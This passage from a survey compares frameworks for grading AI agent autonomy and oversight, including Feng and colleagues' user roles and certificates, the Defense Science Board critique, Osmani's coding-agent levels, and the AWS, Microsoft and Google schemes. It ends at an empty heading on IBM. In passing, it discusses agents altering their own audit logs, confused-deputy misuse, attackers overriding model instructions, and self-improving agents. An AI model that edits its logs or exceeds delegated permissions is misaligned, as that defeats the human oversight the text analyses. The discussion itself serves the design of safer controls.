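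An off-switch is useful against danger but poorly suited to correcting ordinary mistakes. Suppose the log shows that the agent has picked an outdated dataset. An approver who required approval for downloads might have caught this, and a consultant could have asked for a different source. An observer can only stop the project or accept a flawed report. The switch also works only if someone is watching and understands the log well enough to know when to use it. Stopping the agent may also cause harm if it is halfway through a change, such as moving records from one database to another.

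Level 5 also requires more than running without supervision, because the user must have no way to influence the agent. An expense agent that files claims all night but lets the employee correct it in the morning is therefore below level 5. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may exceed the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions when user involvement makes the result worse, for example because the material is too complex for people to follow, and when the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation.

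Some older arrangements are hard to place among these roles. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, the computer acts unless someone objects in time, which puts the user between approver and observer. The user has more control than an off-switch provides, but only if they can respond in time. An employee who gets an hour to veto a claim at three in the morning, for example, has no real control over it.

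### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to verify an agent's level, since a developer's own label may be wrong or flattering. They propose a certificate that caps the agent's level for one particular setup. It would be a digital document in the agent's metadata, which other developers and agents could read before working with the agent. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit model evaluator such as METR, or a company.

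A developer would submit a working agent to the certificate issuer, together with an "autonomy case". Feng and colleagues model this on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular context. In an autonomy case, the developer states what the agent must do to qualify, argues that it does so, gives the evidence and defines the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer has to show that the agent behaves at the claimed level "and no higher". The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, it gets the certificate; otherwise, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.

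For an expense agent at level 3, testers might submit a bill for two guests and a receipt in an unreadable currency, then check that the agent shows its plan and asks for advice at the right moments. Passing these tests would make it likely, but not certain, that the agent also asks in untested cases. Because tests cover only a sample of what the agent might do, they cannot prove that it operates "no higher" than level 3.

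Even small changes to the setup can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent ought to ask for approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard changes which tasks it and the user can hand to each other. The developer would then repeat the procedure, although a minor update could go through faster. This could burden developers who update the model or prompts every few weeks. A developer who rents a model from another company might not know that the model has changed.

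The certificates would help evaluators decide what to test. At levels 4 and 5, evaluators would concentrate on long-term planning, and at levels 2 and 3 on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback. A level 3 certificate could also support a broader safety case, as evidence that the agent will seek advice before it acts in a high-stakes setting. Feng and colleagues also see a use for certificates in systems with several agents, because agents that are all at level 1 will all wait for instructions, while agents that are all at level 5 may communicate so little that people find the system hard to steer or debug.

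A buyer could learn little from a certificate about how much damage an agent can do, so they would also need to know the agent's permissions. Feng and colleagues describe a possible procedure for issuing certificates but report no trial of it.

### Objections to a single scale

Long before AI agents, critics argued that no single number can describe how people and machines share work. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels. It called them "counter-productive" and recommended a different framework.

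The board argues mainly that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and that the division of labour can differ for each function and change from one moment to the next. A drone might take off automatically and then follow a route set by a person, while software tracks a target and another person decides what to do about it. Assigning the drone a single level for the whole flight, such as level 4 or level 6, would not describe these differences.

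According to the board, the trouble began when military planners misread Sheridan's levels. The levels were terms for describing who was doing what at a given moment in a mission, but the planners treated them as a roadmap in which each level was a harder technical milestone than the one before. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's comment from 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

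The board blames this approach for designs that cope badly with surprises and need extra staff. Developers concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and tools that operators needed. The board reports that a single drone patrol could require 170 support staff, but attributes this mostly to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 simultaneous patrols to 85 around the clock. The example shows that "unmanned" systems can need many people, but it doesn't show that the levels were responsible.

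Instead of levels, the board proposed looking at a system in three ways. Designers would ask what automation does for each kind of user, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission. They would ask how its role changes over the course of the mission. They would also examine trade-offs, such as the one between excellent performance in expected conditions and the ability to adapt to unexpected ones. This approach is more informative than a number but much harder to summarize.

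Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), go further and question whether autonomy is a single property. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A system can have much of one and little of the other, so it has no obvious place on a single scale. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. The Defense Science Board's report prompted their article, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

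Feng and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because they define autonomy only as self-directedness and treat capability separately. The objection about subtasks still applies. Their approver-level agent needs permission to log in to a website but chooses datasets without asking. "Level 4" describes the overall arrangement and doesn't show that the agent has complete freedom in choosing datasets, which is one of the most important decisions.

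*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which the effects of automation depended on which subtasks the system did, not just on how much of the task it did. People performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly with the system than when either the person or the system generated them alone. Automating the choice between options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly.

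Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to automation forces a choice between them, so he treats them as separate dimensions. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene, and playing the piano is the reverse. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. An expense agent could also do all the work and still let the employee preview, edit and undo everything. Those controls would lower its level on Feng and colleagues' scale, whereas in Shneiderman's scheme it would have the same automation with more human control. Some trade-off remains, because the agent saves less time if the employee has to check every claim.

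#### The case for keeping levels

Researchers who use levels have conceded some of this. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the engineer David Kaber opened a special issue of a human factors journal with a critique of the framework. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the four-stage model, arguing that designers could address "some of Kaber's concerns" by simplifying it in places and elaborating it in others.

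The defenders' best argument is that levels help predict people's workload and performance. Defenders combine the level of automation with the stage of the work it applies to, and call the result the degree of automation. In a pooled analysis of earlier studies, a higher degree was associated with less work for people and better results in normal operation, but worse human performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

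Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe trained operators in complex workplaces, where teamwork and trust also matter. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the critics' experiment found no effect of the degree of automation, and so could not properly test the trade-off. Their reply defends the trade-off against one study but does not show that it holds in a real control room.

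In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats the level of autonomy as one design choice, alongside which functions to automate and when. Levels are easier to defend as descriptions of one function at one time than as labels for whole products.

#### Two axes for coding agents

The problem has grown now that one programmer can run many agents at once. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that a popular single scale for AI coding confuses how far one agent may go alone with how well a person can coordinate several. Osmani calls these "agency" and "orchestration", although his "agency" is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy. Low orchestration means one agent working on one thing. At the middle level, several agents work in separate copies of the code. At the high end, a managing agent takes tasks from a queue, assigns them to other agents and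 involves a person only when something fails.

Osmani nevertheless combines the two axes into six numbered levels. At level 0, an agent suggests changes. At level 1, it makes them but asks before anything consequential. At level 2, it completes a well-defined task, and at level 3, it works towards a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition. At level 4, several agents work in parallel, and at level 5, a managing agent runs them. The first four levels increase an agent's freedom and the last two increase the number of agents, so the result is a single scale again. A programmer who runs ten agents but approves each of their edits ranks high for the number of agents and low for their freedom.

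The more useful part of Osmani's proposal is that it assigns levels to tasks rather than products, so a programmer may use several levels in one day. Osmani would set each level by asking how quickly people would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it and what evidence would show that the work is right. A rewrite of a payment system can justify a lot of autonomy if it has strong tests, reviewer agents and an easy way to restore the old version. Automated documentation may justify less if there is no authoritative source to check it against.

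This practical advice isn't backed by data, but it addresses the Defense Science Board's objection that systems do not stay at one level for an entire mission. The expense agent could file a €12 taxi receipt by itself because the finance department can easily reverse the payment. It could ask the employee about a hotel bill for two guests because no document in the mailbox shows who should pay.

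## How AWS classifies agentic systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells tools for building agents and advises customers on how to use them. Its advice includes at least three classifications of agentic systems: one for executives, one for customers who run SAP's business software, and one for security teams. The security classification, the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, is the most detailed.

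### Levels for executives and stages for SAP customers

AWS's *The rise of autonomous agents*, a 2025 post to help business leaders plan their use of agents, describes four levels.

| Level | What the system decides | AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chain | Nothing; people set the actions and their order | Copying invoice data from PDFs into a database |
| 2. Workflow | The order of actions that people have defined | Drafting customer emails |
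| 3. Partially autonomous | How to reach a given goal, using tools for one field | Resolving support tickets across several systems |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Its goals as well as its plan, across fields and with little or no oversight | Finding, summarising and synthesising information for strategic research |

The levels measure how much of the procedure the system works out for itself. Level 1 needs no language model, and much of Level 2 is what Anthropic calls a workflow. AWS estimated that in the first quarter of 2025 most agentic applications were still at Levels 1 and 2. Many of these were therefore not agents by Anthropic's definition. A few applications were early attempts at Level 3 in narrow fields, generally with fewer than 30 tools.

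The top level is hard to define. AWS compares agents with cars and describes Level 4 for cars as full autonomy "in specific domains", but its own Level 4 agent works "across domains", which is closer to SAE's level 5. One of the post's case studies also has features of both Level 3 and Level 4. The biotechnology company Genentech has an agent that breaks research questions into steps, adapts to what it finds and queries the company's databases. This is much like the research that illustrates Level 4, but the agent works with tools for one field, as at Level 3.

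AWS's *Agentic AI*, an undated page in its guide for SAP customers, describes an evolution in four stages. Generative AI assistants, such as early chatbots and writing aids, respond to prompts. Generative AI agents use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, but still rely on prompts. Agentic AI systems act without waiting for a prompt, while a person stays "on the loop". Autonomous AI agents are teams of specialised agents that run whole business processes, while people move from oversight to governance.

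The stages combine a system's independence with its number of agents, so it is unclear where to place a single agent that runs unattended for months, or a team of agents that asks permission before every step. AWS also uses the term "human in the loop" for first-stage assistants, although a chatbot takes no action for a person to approve.

### The scoping matrix and its calendar example

AWS published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* on 21 November 2025 to help organisations choose security controls. It explains why an earlier matrix for generative AI was not enough. In a simple chat application, an attack affects one request and its response, but a compromised agent could carry out unauthorised transactions or work against its owner for a long time before anyone noticed.

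AWS defines agency as "the scope of actions an AI system is permitted and enabled to take". Autonomy is how far the system can decide and act without human intervention, including when it runs, how it chooses between actions and whether it needs approval. Managing agency requires permissions and boundaries, while managing autonomy requires oversight.

AWS's first illustration blurs these definitions. It contrasts an agent with no agency, which follows a workflow people defined, with an agent with full agency, which decides for itself how to reach a goal. But choosing a method is a form of independent decision-making, which AWS's own definitions place under autonomy.

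The matrix has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings.

In **Scope 1 (no agency)**, a user asks the agent to find a time to meet a colleague. The agent searches both calendars through a Model Context Protocol connection and reports the best times. It cannot book anything, so the user sets up the meeting.

**Scope 2, prescribed agency.** The agent does the same search, recommends a time and offers to send the invitation. It can ask the user for missing information, but it changes the calendars only after the user approves.

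In **Scope 3, supervised agency**, the user again makes the request, but the agent picks the best slot and adds the meeting to everyone's calendar under the user's identity without asking. The user can still step in. An agent at this scope may ask for guidance but can continue without an answer.

In **Scope 4 (full agency)**, the calendar agent can book a meeting without anyone asking for one. A different agent summarises a web conference, and the calendar agent reads in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday. It finds a time when all six are free and books the session. If the summary is wrong about what they agreed, the agent invites them to a meeting they didn't want.

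In the calendar example, the agent gains the ability to change calendars at Scope 2, no longer needs approval at Scope 3 and no longer waits for a request at Scope 4. Its access to calendars may well be the same in all three scopes.

Scope 4 also covers much more than systems like the calendar agent. AWS lists among its characteristics a high degree of autonomy in setting goals and a "capability for recursive self-improvement". The calendar agent has neither, since people told it what to look for in the meeting notes. Scope 4 therefore includes both ordinary scheduled assistants and systems that rewrite themselves, although the two would need very different precautions.

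### How the controls grow

For each scope, AWS lists controls in six areas, which it calls security dimensions. The lowest and highest scopes show the range.

| Security dimension | Scope 1 | Scope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity context | User and service logins; read-only permissions | Continuous checks on identity, including proof of the agent's own |
| Data, memory and state protection | Permissions for local files and resources | Access rights that adapt to the agent's behaviour |
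| Audit and logging | Local activity logs and change tracking | Continuous logs of behaviour, which software searches for patterns |
| Agent and model controls | Isolated processes; checks on inputs and outputs | Anomaly detection and automatic containment |
| Agency perimeters and policies | Fixed limits on actions and resources | Limits that adjust to the context |
| Orchestration | Fixed paths through one or a few systems | Several agents that coordinate their work and discover new services |

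#### Identity

At Scope 1, it is enough to verify the user and the service and give the agent read-only access to the systems it needs. For Scope 2, AWS also recommends multi-factor authentication for approvers, cryptographically signed decisions and approvals that expire after a set time. Without a time limit, an old approval might still work after circumstances have changed.

From Scope 3 onward, the agent needs its own identity and delegated authority to act for the user. This lets an auditor tell whether the user booked a meeting or the agent booked it for them. At Scope 4, AWS adds continuous verification and attestation, which is evidence of the agent's identity.

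These measures partly address the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with few permissions uses an agent with more permissions to do something they could not do themselves. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the director's calendar could ask an agent that is. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* web page states that an agent should not let anyone do more than they are entitled to do. This is fairly simple when a user makes a request, because the agent can use that user's permissions.

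Assigning permissions to an agent is harder at Scope 4. In the whiteboard example, the agent uses the identity of "the user who is asking for the meeting", but six people agreed to meet and none of them asked the agent for anything. Someone has to decide in advance whose permissions apply.

#### Audit and logging

The logs differ by scope because people have a different role in each. Scope 1 needs a record of activity and any changes. Scope 2 adds what the agent recommended, what the person decided and how the approval took place. At Scope 3 there may be no approval to record, so AWS asks for a log of every action and the reasoning behind it. Scope 4 adds continuous monitoring and software that links related incidents.

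AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI for public sector*, guidance from 26 May 2026, separates logging into two layers. The first records which functions the agent called, under which identity, when and with what settings. The second records why, including the prompt, the reasoning and the alternatives the agent considered. If an agent changes a firewall rule, the first log shows the change and the second shows what triggered it. AWS considers both necessary in regulated settings.

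For the hotel claim, the action log would show that the agent filed €180 and when. Only the decision log would show that it accepted a conference booking as the reason for exceeding the limit. The decision log is weaker evidence, because the model generates the reasoning in it, and that reasoning may not accurately describe what caused the action. Both logs are useless if the agent can alter them. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a 2026 post, compares giving an agent that ability to letting employees edit their own audit logs.

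#### Controls that change during use

AWS argues that human work shifts at higher scopes instead of disappearing. People approve fewer actions but spend more time auditing the agent and maintaining more complex controls. A company that moves an agent from Scope 2 to Scope 3 to save labour should subtract the cost of this extra work from the expected savings.

AWS also recommends "graceful degradation", in which the system automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event. If the calendar agent suddenly booked hundreds of meetings, the software could require approval for each new one or disable the agent. An agent's scope can therefore change while it is running, which partly answers the Defense Science Board's objection to fixed levels.

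The adjustable limits at Scope 4 fit less well with AWS's later advice. In 2025, AWS listed "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation" among the controls for this scope. In its 2026 principles, AWS instead recommends starting with fixed rules outside the model, because attackers can override instructions given to the model. It adds that specialised agents might later replace some of these rules. The two positions are compatible only if every self-adjusting limit stays within a fixed one. On its web page for the matrix, AWS also rules out any Scope 4 agent acting outside its designed purpose, which supports this reading.

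### Where Scope 2 ends and Scope 3 begins

According to AWS, many organisations find the boundary between Scope 2 and Scope 3 the least clear. The public-sector guidance places a system at Scope 2 if a person must review and confirm every change, and at Scope 3 or higher if the system can make any change without a person explicitly approving "that specific action".

In AWS's example, a Scope 2 agent drafts a plan to repair a faulty configuration and waits for an engineer to approve it. A Scope 3 agent detects the fault, applies a "preapproved" fix and notifies the team. Scope 2 therefore requires approval of the specific plan, and general permission given in advance does not count.

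The 2026 test is stricter than some of the original wording. In 2025, AWS described Scope 2 as requiring approval for "all actions of consequence", which allows trivial changes without approval. Suppose the calendar agent places a provisional hold in the user's own calendar before it asks about the invitation. The hold is easy to remove and affects nobody else, but the user didn't specifically approve it, so under the 2026 test, the agent is at Scope 3.

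Besides the approval test, AWS compares the two scopes on other attributes, and a system can match Scope 2 on some and Scope 3 on others. Scope 2 systems use a fixed set of tools and a single-step or linear workflow, while Scope 3 systems choose tools as they go and follow branching workflows. An agent that plans freely, selects its own tools and asks before every change has the approval process of Scope 2 and the design of Scope 3. AWS presents the approval test as the deciding criterion, which makes sense for security because an agent that doesn't need approval can do damage before anyone checks its actions.

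Scope 3 also relies on what Safin and Balta call escalation, which depends on the agent's judgement. AWS expects a good Scope 3 agent to detect when a decision exceeds its authority or when it is too uncertain to continue. It should then tell a person what it tried, why it is uncertain and which options it recommends. An agent that fails to detect this will carry on, so the boundaries people set in advance have to cover the cases it misses.

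### Two properties on one scale

AWS states that agency and autonomy can vary independently. Its example is an agent that can perform many actions but needs approval for each one, "or vice versa". But in its table of scopes the two rise together, from "none" at Scope 1 to "limited" at Scope 2, "high" at Scope 3 and "full" at Scope 4.

The differences between the calendar agents show which systems the scale leaves out. An agent may be read-only, able to make changes with approval, or able to make them without approval. In each case, either a person or the agent itself may start the work. That gives six combinations for four scopes:

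| | A person starts the work | The agent starts the work |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Scope 1 | No scope fits |
| Changes things after approval | Scope 2 | No scope fits |
| Changes things without approval | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |

Ordinary products fall into both gaps. Safin and Balta's monitor of new legislation starts work on its own but cannot alter official records. Google Cloud's supply-chain agent reacts to an alert about a disrupted shipment but orders replacements only if a person approves. The 2026 test would put the supply-chain agent at Scope 2, even though AWS describes systems at that scope as human-initiated.

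A system with high agency and low autonomy fits badly for another reason. A finance agent might be able to make payments, delete records and amend supplier contracts, but only with approval for each action. The approvals put it at Scope 2, where AWS calls agency "limited". The calendar agent that asks before sending an invitation is also at Scope 2, so the matrix prescribes the same controls for both. But a careless approval may let the finance agent send money to the wrong supplier, which is more serious than an unnecessary calendar invitation.

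AWS could reply that approval does limit agency, because its definition also covers how far a human "bounds an agent's actions". The finance agent would then have little agency, since it can do nothing consequential alone. But every approval requirement would then lower both agency and autonomy, and AWS would have to give up the claim that an agent can be high in one and low in the other. A more practical defence is that four sets of controls are easier to apply than a separate set for every combination. Security teams can then add safeguards for powerful tools, as long as they don't assume that the label "limited" is accurate.

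Huang (2025) made a similar criticism in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, less than a month after the matrix appeared. Huang describes a fraud-detection agent that scans millions of transactions a day and decides which patterns to investigate, but can only flag transactions, not block them. Huang also objects to calling read-only systems "no agency", because an agent that chooses what to search for and how to combine the results can expose private data without changing anything. The objection is strongest for agents that plan their own searches, because systems in AWS's Scope 1 are supposed to follow fixed paths.

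Huang's alternative is a grid of nine cells. One axis separates read-only, write-only and read/write access, and the other runs from low to high independence. Each cell gets a risk score,

$$R = d \times a$$

where $d$ is 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for both, and $a$ is 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high independence. The fraud agent scores 1 × 3 = 3. A write-only agent that needs approval for every action scores 2 × 1 = 2. But Huang argues in the text that the fraud agent is "inherently lower risk" than the write-only one, so the formula reverses the ranking. The grid describes systems better than the matrix does, but multiplying the two numbers loses much of that advantage.

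### Disagreements among AWS's own schemes

The levels for executives and the scopes for security teams can rank the same systems in nearly opposite order. The 2026 approval test makes the conflict clear:

| System | Level for executives | Place in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that copies invoice data into a database | 1, the lowest | Scope 3 or higher if nobody approves each entry, although its fixed path resembles Scope 1 |
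| Agent that resolves support tickets on its own | 3 | Scope 3 or higher |
| Research agent that only gathers and summarises | 4, the highest | Scope 1 by its read-only access, although it plans like a Scope 3 system |

The research agent is "fully autonomous" in one classification, but its access is characteristic of "no agency" in the other. Both rankings are reasonable because they measure different things. Executives want to know how much thinking a system can take over, and research involves a lot of it. Security teams want to know how much damage a system can do, and a simple bot with access to the accounts can do more than a sophisticated system that only reads. The two scales get confused when an executive asks for a "Level 4" agent and the security team takes that to mean Scope 4.

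AWS's definitions of agency and autonomy also vary. AWS's *What is Agentic AI?* explains agency as the ability "to act independently", which the matrix calls autonomy. AWS's *Agentic AI* (the Generative AI Lens page, not the SAP page of the same title) uses nearly the same wording and gives a low degree of agency to a workflow that sorts incoming documents. AWS's *Document revisions* (2025) dates the Lens's section on agentic AI to 19 November 2025, two days before the matrix. In AWS's *Agent patterns*, agency means acting with purpose on someone's behalf, and autonomy means acting "without human or external control". By this definition of autonomy, an agent that waits for approval would not be autonomous, whereas the matrix gives it limited autonomy.

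### Which version is current

AWS (2026) still uses the matrix for security, naming it in the February edition of its security reference architecture as the framework that "defines the autonomy and agency given to an agent". The public-sector guidance of May 2026 keeps the same four scopes and adds the approval test, so it is the best source for borderline cases. The levels for executives are still useful for describing planning ability, but the estimate published with them of how companies use agents dates from early 2025.

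AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a newer collection of design advice, uses yet another set of names for levels of autonomy. Its *Design principles* lists observer, assistant, autonomous and orchestrator, and its *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* adds "innovator" at the top. The names are older than the matrix, because they come from a business strategy guide of August 2025. That guide's *Focus area 1* gives the example of an innovator that analyses market trends and recommends new sources of revenue, so AWS again illustrates its highest category with a system that only reads and advises.

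The Lens also classifies individual actions by impact and reversibility, in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. This supplements the matrix, which the Lens still recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. That page is stricter about small changes, and suggests that even low-risk writes should need one reviewer and only reading should be automatic.

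That page also allows a reviewer to approve a narrow type of operation once, so that later operations of the same type need no new approval. Under the May 2026 test, this would move an agent from Scope 2 to Scope 3, even if every other change still required a person's approval.

Like Osmani's levels for tasks, these tiers suit mixed products better than a single scope does. The expense agent could file taxi receipts by itself, notify the employee when it files a hotel bill above the limit, and ask before it changes the bank account for reimbursements. The matrix would put the whole agent at Scope 3 or higher just because it files taxi receipts by itself. In its 2026 principles, AWS recommends extending autonomy one type of operation at a time. A company would record what its agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and would move from prior approval to later review only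 when the record was good. AWS expects limits on some actions to stay in place however well the agent performs, because the possible consequences are unacceptable.

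## How Microsoft, Google and IBM describe the categories

Microsoft, Google and IBM sell much the same range of systems as AWS but categorize them differently. For example, a program might search a company's travel policy and answer questions about it. Microsoft calls this program an agent, Google puts it at the lowest level that counts as an agent, and IBM describes it as generative AI, which it contrasts with agentic AI.

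### Microsoft's retrieval, task and autonomous agents

Microsoft arranges agents from simple to advanced. Retrieval agents find information and answer questions. Task agents can also carry out actions, and autonomous agents can start work without a request.

Microsoft's *How our employees are extending enterprise AI with custom retrieval agents* describes a retrieval agent as Copilot plus its creator's instructions and a particular set of data. Someone in a finance department could make one in minutes by selecting the folder that contains the travel policy and writing a few lines about how to answer questions. The result is a retrieval assistant, but Microsoft counts it as the simplest kind of agent.

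Microsoft's IT department uses the category of retrieval agent to help decide how much review an agent needs. The department judges risk largely by the data an agent can reach and the actions it can take. Retrieval agents mostly read data within the company's own Microsoft 365 environment, and when they connect to outside sources, they fetch data without sending any out. The department therefore lets every employee build them under preset rules, and software does most of the checking. More complex agents need a fuller review, which can include threat modelling and a privacy assessment.

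Retrieval agents get little scrutiny, but Microsoft's platform would still block a manager from building one that rates employees by their attendance at meetings. Some of the company's examples of retrieval agents do more than retrieve. One writes first drafts of blog posts from internal documents and the internet, and another can turn a customer's usage data into a PowerPoint file. Like copilots, these agents produce drafts, and a person decides what to do with each draft.

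Microsoft defines autonomous agents, at the advanced end of its range, by what starts their work. *Deep dive on Autonomous Agents* (2025), a Microsoft webinar for business customers, describes an agent that begins work in response to an event, such as the arrival of a support case. The agent chooses its next steps, can direct other agents and asks for help. A Microsoft training module likewise describes autonomous agents as running tasks without human intervention but requesting human input when needed. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the person would be a consultant or an approver, because an agent at the observer level never asks for help.

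"Autonomous" therefore describes how the work starts more than what the agent may do. In one customer example from the webinar, the agent only flags unusual freight invoices for employees to analyse. For a process that "behaves the same every time", Microsoft recommends Power Automate, its tool for fixed workflows. This matches Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents.

### Copilots for people, agents for processes

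Microsoft also distinguishes agents from Copilot in *AI at work what are agents how do they help businesses*. It describes Copilot as a personal assistant that adapts to one user's job and habits, while agents "execute business processes" that may involve many employees. An agent might take a customer's order, substitute items that are out of stock and arrange the shipping. Microsoft compares Copilot to a smartphone and agents to its apps, since people can give agents instructions through Copilot.

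This distinction is about whom or what a system serves, which doesn't determine how much it does alone. An assistant that rearranges one manager's calendar overnight serves a person, but it does far more by itself than a question-and-answer agent for the human resources department, which serves a process.

Microsoft does not apply the distinction strictly. The webinar defines agents as apps that work "alongside or on behalf of a person, team or organization", and Microsoft has listed Copilot for Sales, Copilot for Service and Copilot for Finance among its agents. Autopilot, its always-on agent, is explicitly personal. The distinction still helps decide who is responsible for a system. An employee can look after a personal copilot, but a company has to put someone in charge of an agent that handles everyone's expense claims.

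### Microsoft's phases and patterns of work

Microsoft has a separate set of categories for how people and agents share work. Its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 31,000 workers, describes three phases in a company's use of AI. In the first, AI is an assistant that helps people do the same work better and faster. In the second, agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on specific tasks at a person's direction, such as writing a plan to launch a product. In the third, people set the direction while agents run entire processes and check in as needed. In a supply chain, for example, agents would handle logistics while people resolved exceptions and managed supplier relationships.

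The phases describe organisations, so they are a poor guide to individual products. Microsoft expected many companies to be in all three at once. In its webinar from the same year, Microsoft presented nearly the same sequence as "levels of AI transformation", except that agents at the middle level "complete tasks autonomously". A scale of autonomy would need to specify whether an agent in that phase works autonomously or at a person's direction.

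On 5 May 2026, Microsoft revised the scheme. Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) names four patterns after the person's role:

- An author produces the work and calls on AI when needed. The employee fills in the expense form and asks a chatbot what a term means.
- An editor states what they want, then edits and approves a first draft. The employee corrects the copilot's version of the form.
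- A director writes a specification and hands over a whole task, such as filing every receipt from a trip.
- An orchestrator designs a system in which several agents work in parallel and pass exceptions to a person.

These resemble Feng and colleagues' roles for the user, but an orchestrator needs several agents. A single agent that files each claim when the receipt arrives doesn't quite fit, because nobody gives it a task and it has no other agents to work with. Osmani's levels for coding agents have the same problem.

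Microsoft no longer treats the most independent arrangement as the goal, and advises managers to match each kind of work to a suitable pattern instead of giving it all to orchestrators. Its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, published on the same day, drops the sequence. It describes four modes of working with AI (asking, exploration, delegation and collaboration), which depend on how a person engages with the work and how much they use the agent. Someone could delegate their expense claims and explore ideas for a presentation on the same afternoon. The modes are an improvement on the phases of 2025, but publishing two sets of four categories on one day makes Microsoft's vocabulary harder to learn.

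### Google's five levels

*Introduction to Agents* (Blount, Gulli and colleagues, 2025) divides systems into five levels. Google first used the guide in an online course, and *A developer's guide to production-ready AI agents* (Patlolla and Nawalgaria, 2026), a post on Google Cloud's blog, recommends it to developers.

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Core reasoning system | A language model alone | Explaining the rules of baseball |
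| 1. Connected problem-solver | Tools, such as a search engine or a database | Looking up the score of last night's game |
| 2. Strategic problem-solver | A plan with several steps, and a choice of information for each | Finding a good coffee shop halfway between two offices |
| 3. Collaborative multi-agent system | A team of specialised agents | Preparing the launch of a pair of headphones |
| 4. Self-evolving system | The ability to create tools or agents that it lacks | Building a new agent to monitor social media during the launch |

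A Level 2 agent can use the result of one step to write the next query, which nobody could have written in advance. In the coffee shop example, the agent gives both addresses to a map tool, which returns the town of Millbrae as the halfway point. It then writes a query for coffee shops in Millbrae with at least four stars. Blount and colleagues call selecting the information for each step "context engineering".

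At Level 3, a project manager agent assigns the market research, the press release and the product web page to three other agents. At Level 4, the manager finds that no agent on the team can track public reactions to the headphones, so it calls a tool that builds one. In November 2025, Blount and colleagues thought that weak reasoning held back teams of agents. Models have improved considerably since then.

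Each level adds a component or an ability, and Blount and colleagues call the scheme a "taxonomy of capabilities". Supervision is almost absent from it. In their account of the basic agent loop, either a user or an automated trigger can start the work. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the guide treats human involvement as a tool an agent can use to pause and request confirmation. An agent at level 1 or above could have such a tool or lack it.

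Permissions don't determine the level either. The coffee shop agent is Level 2 and only reads, but another Level 2 example reads a flight confirmation and adds the flight to the user's calendar. A Level 4 system might need a person to approve every agent it creates, while a Level 1 system with access to a payment service might send money unsupervised. The levels help an architect estimate how hard a system will be to build, which is their stated purpose, but they are a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

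Retrieval is hard to classify. Blount and colleagues list retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) among the tools of a Level 1 agent, and Google Cloud describes retrieval as technically an agent's "most foundational tool". But Blount and colleagues also write that an agent is more than "an AI model in a static workflow", and the common form of RAG, in which the model plays no part in the search, sounds like one. In the baseball example, the model itself recognises that it needs a search. A travel-policy assistant clearly fits Level 1 only if its model does the same.

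### Google Cloud's bots, assistants and agents

Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?*, updated in April 2026, uses a simpler comparison for a general business audience. In this scheme, bots follow predefined rules and respond to triggers or commands. Assistants respond to a user's requests and may recommend actions, but the user makes the decisions. Agents work proactively towards a goal and can make decisions independently. A chatbot like ChatGPT is an assistant because it doesn't follow predefined rules.

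Here, the categories depend largely on whether the user or the system decides, so they can contradict the five levels. The coffee shop system is a Level 2 agent in the guide for developers, but by Google Cloud's comparison it is an assistant, because it responds to a request and lets the user choose where to go.

Google Cloud also defines assistants as "AI agents designed as applications or products to collaborate directly with users". This makes an assistant a kind of agent, although the comparison treats the two as different. The same article also distinguishes "surface agents", which usually respond to a user's query, from "background agents", which respond to events and have little or no contact with people. The definition and the comparison are compatible if assistants are surface agents and "agent" in the comparison means a background agent, but Google Cloud does not say this explicitly.

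### IBM's assistants and agents

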